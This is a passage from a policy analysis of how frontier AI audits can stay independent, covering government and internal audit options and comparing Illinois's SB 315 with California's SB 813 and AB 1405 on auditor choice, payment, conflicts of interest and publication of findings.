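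A government could carry out the audits itself. It would choose the assessors, pay them from taxes and receive the findings directly, so the developer would control none of these. Brundage and colleagues think governments will probably have to take part in level 4 audits, which may depend on secret intelligence and the power to enforce the result. But they do not want to rely entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise, staff and speed.

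Government assessors can have the same conflict as private ones. If the British institute finds a weakness, suggests a repair and then tests the repaired model, it is judging the result of its own advice. A large institute could give the two jobs to different teams, though both would report to the same director.

Governments also have their own interests, for example when they want to buy a model or see their country's companies succeed. Findings that go only to a government may never reach the public, as happened when the American administration stopped its testing centre from publishing. A law that requires a government to assess models should also specify what the government must publish.

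### Internal audit

An internal audit department works for the company but reports to its board, not to the managers whose work it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers a fully in-house team, an outside provider, and a mix in which an internal head of audit brings in specialists. In every case, the company chooses and pays the auditors, and its board receives the findings. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

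Internal auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and security), and the way the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about the model to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding ways around its safeguards. Audits of the model also need scarce specialists. Audits of how the company makes decisions are cheaper, stay valid longer and use methods that ordinary auditors already know.

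The shortage of experts in this field is a good reason to divide the work. An ordinary internal auditor could check who is allowed to overrule a decision to delay a release, and whether anyone has done so. Organisations such as METR and Apollo could then spend their time on questions about the model that few others can answer.

But the board shares the company's interest in a successful release. It may also find it hard to oppose founders who dominate the company. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself.

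Internal audit would suit some advisers better than external audit, because everyone would understand that they work for the company. They still should not review their own advice when they audit for the board. If the company outsources its whole internal audit department, the provider should not also become its external auditor, because it would be judging controls it had already told the board were working.

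### What American states now require

Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires audits a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In September, California's governor signed SB 813, on organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

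The table compares Illinois's SB 315, using the text of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with California's SB 813, using the final version in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year if it is large | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Whoever wants the assessment |
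| Who pays? | The developer may, but not according to the result | The company under assessment may, at market rates and not according to the result |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | No rule for individual assessments |
| May the auditor have advised the company? | The audit provisions contain no express ban | No express ban, but the state must consider conflicts of interest |
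| When does it start? | Audits from 1 January 2028 | The state has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria |

In Illinois, only companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations need an audit. Smaller companies that train such models must still publish basic information about each one they release and report critical safety incidents to the state. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework and the law's other requirements for frameworks and transparency, so a company with a weak framework could pass. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which might reveal that nobody has the authority to stop a release.

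While the bill was before the state Senate, Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, amendments then clarified who could be one. The final law requires proven competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

It also forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other. This clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The ban may not cover an auditor that sells the developer advice, because the law lets the developer pay for the audit and so evidently doesn't treat every payment as a financial interest. Unpaid advice seems to fall outside the ban. METR could apparently help a developer write its framework for free and audit the company's compliance with it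 the following year.

One argument against this reading is that the law requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants' standards restrict advice to audit clients, so a court might decide that the same limits apply here. But a developer choosing an auditor in 2028 should know beforehand whether they do.

The law also requires auditors to recommend improvements when they find a serious failure to comply. The next year's auditor, who may be the same one, will judge how the developer responded to those recommendations. Financial auditors give the same kind of advice. The law does at least require the auditor to disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff and the lead auditor to sign the results.

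The publication rules are better than many of the terms METR has accepted. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing a secret. But the state is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may be unable to tell whether the developer removed trade secrets or merely embarrassing information. A better law would give them the full text and let the developer redact only the public version.

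Under SB 813, California will instead designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and can suspend or remove them for conflicts of interest that impair their independence. These organizations must be free from the control of the companies they assess and must report changes in their funding every year. No company has to use the framework, but a developer might do so because courts can consider an audit, without treating it as conclusive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

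The state's Government Operations Agency will write the criteria, so it could disqualify recent advisers from assessing their clients. It has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know what a useful audit would look like, but they would also help decide who may audit their employers.

AB 1405 comes closest to restricting advice. According to a summary published by CalMatters, the bill bans audits by anyone with a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. If the signed law keeps those words, they could cover an unpaid adviser, though they do not mention advice and what counts as reasonable is open to argument. According to the same summary, the bill also bans auditors from negotiating for a job with the company while they audit it. Another version,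 summarised by LegiList, included a limit based on whether the company had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so any ban it placed on hiring former advisers would depend on the companies choosing to respect it.

Illinois could close the gap in its law by barring any auditor that has, in the past two years, helped write the developer's framework or build the tests behind it. The ban would need an exception for when no other qualified auditor exists, and a developer that uses the exception should have to publish its reasons. California's agency could add a similar rule to its criteria without a new law. Both states have until January 2028, when developers in Illinois will first have to hire auditors.
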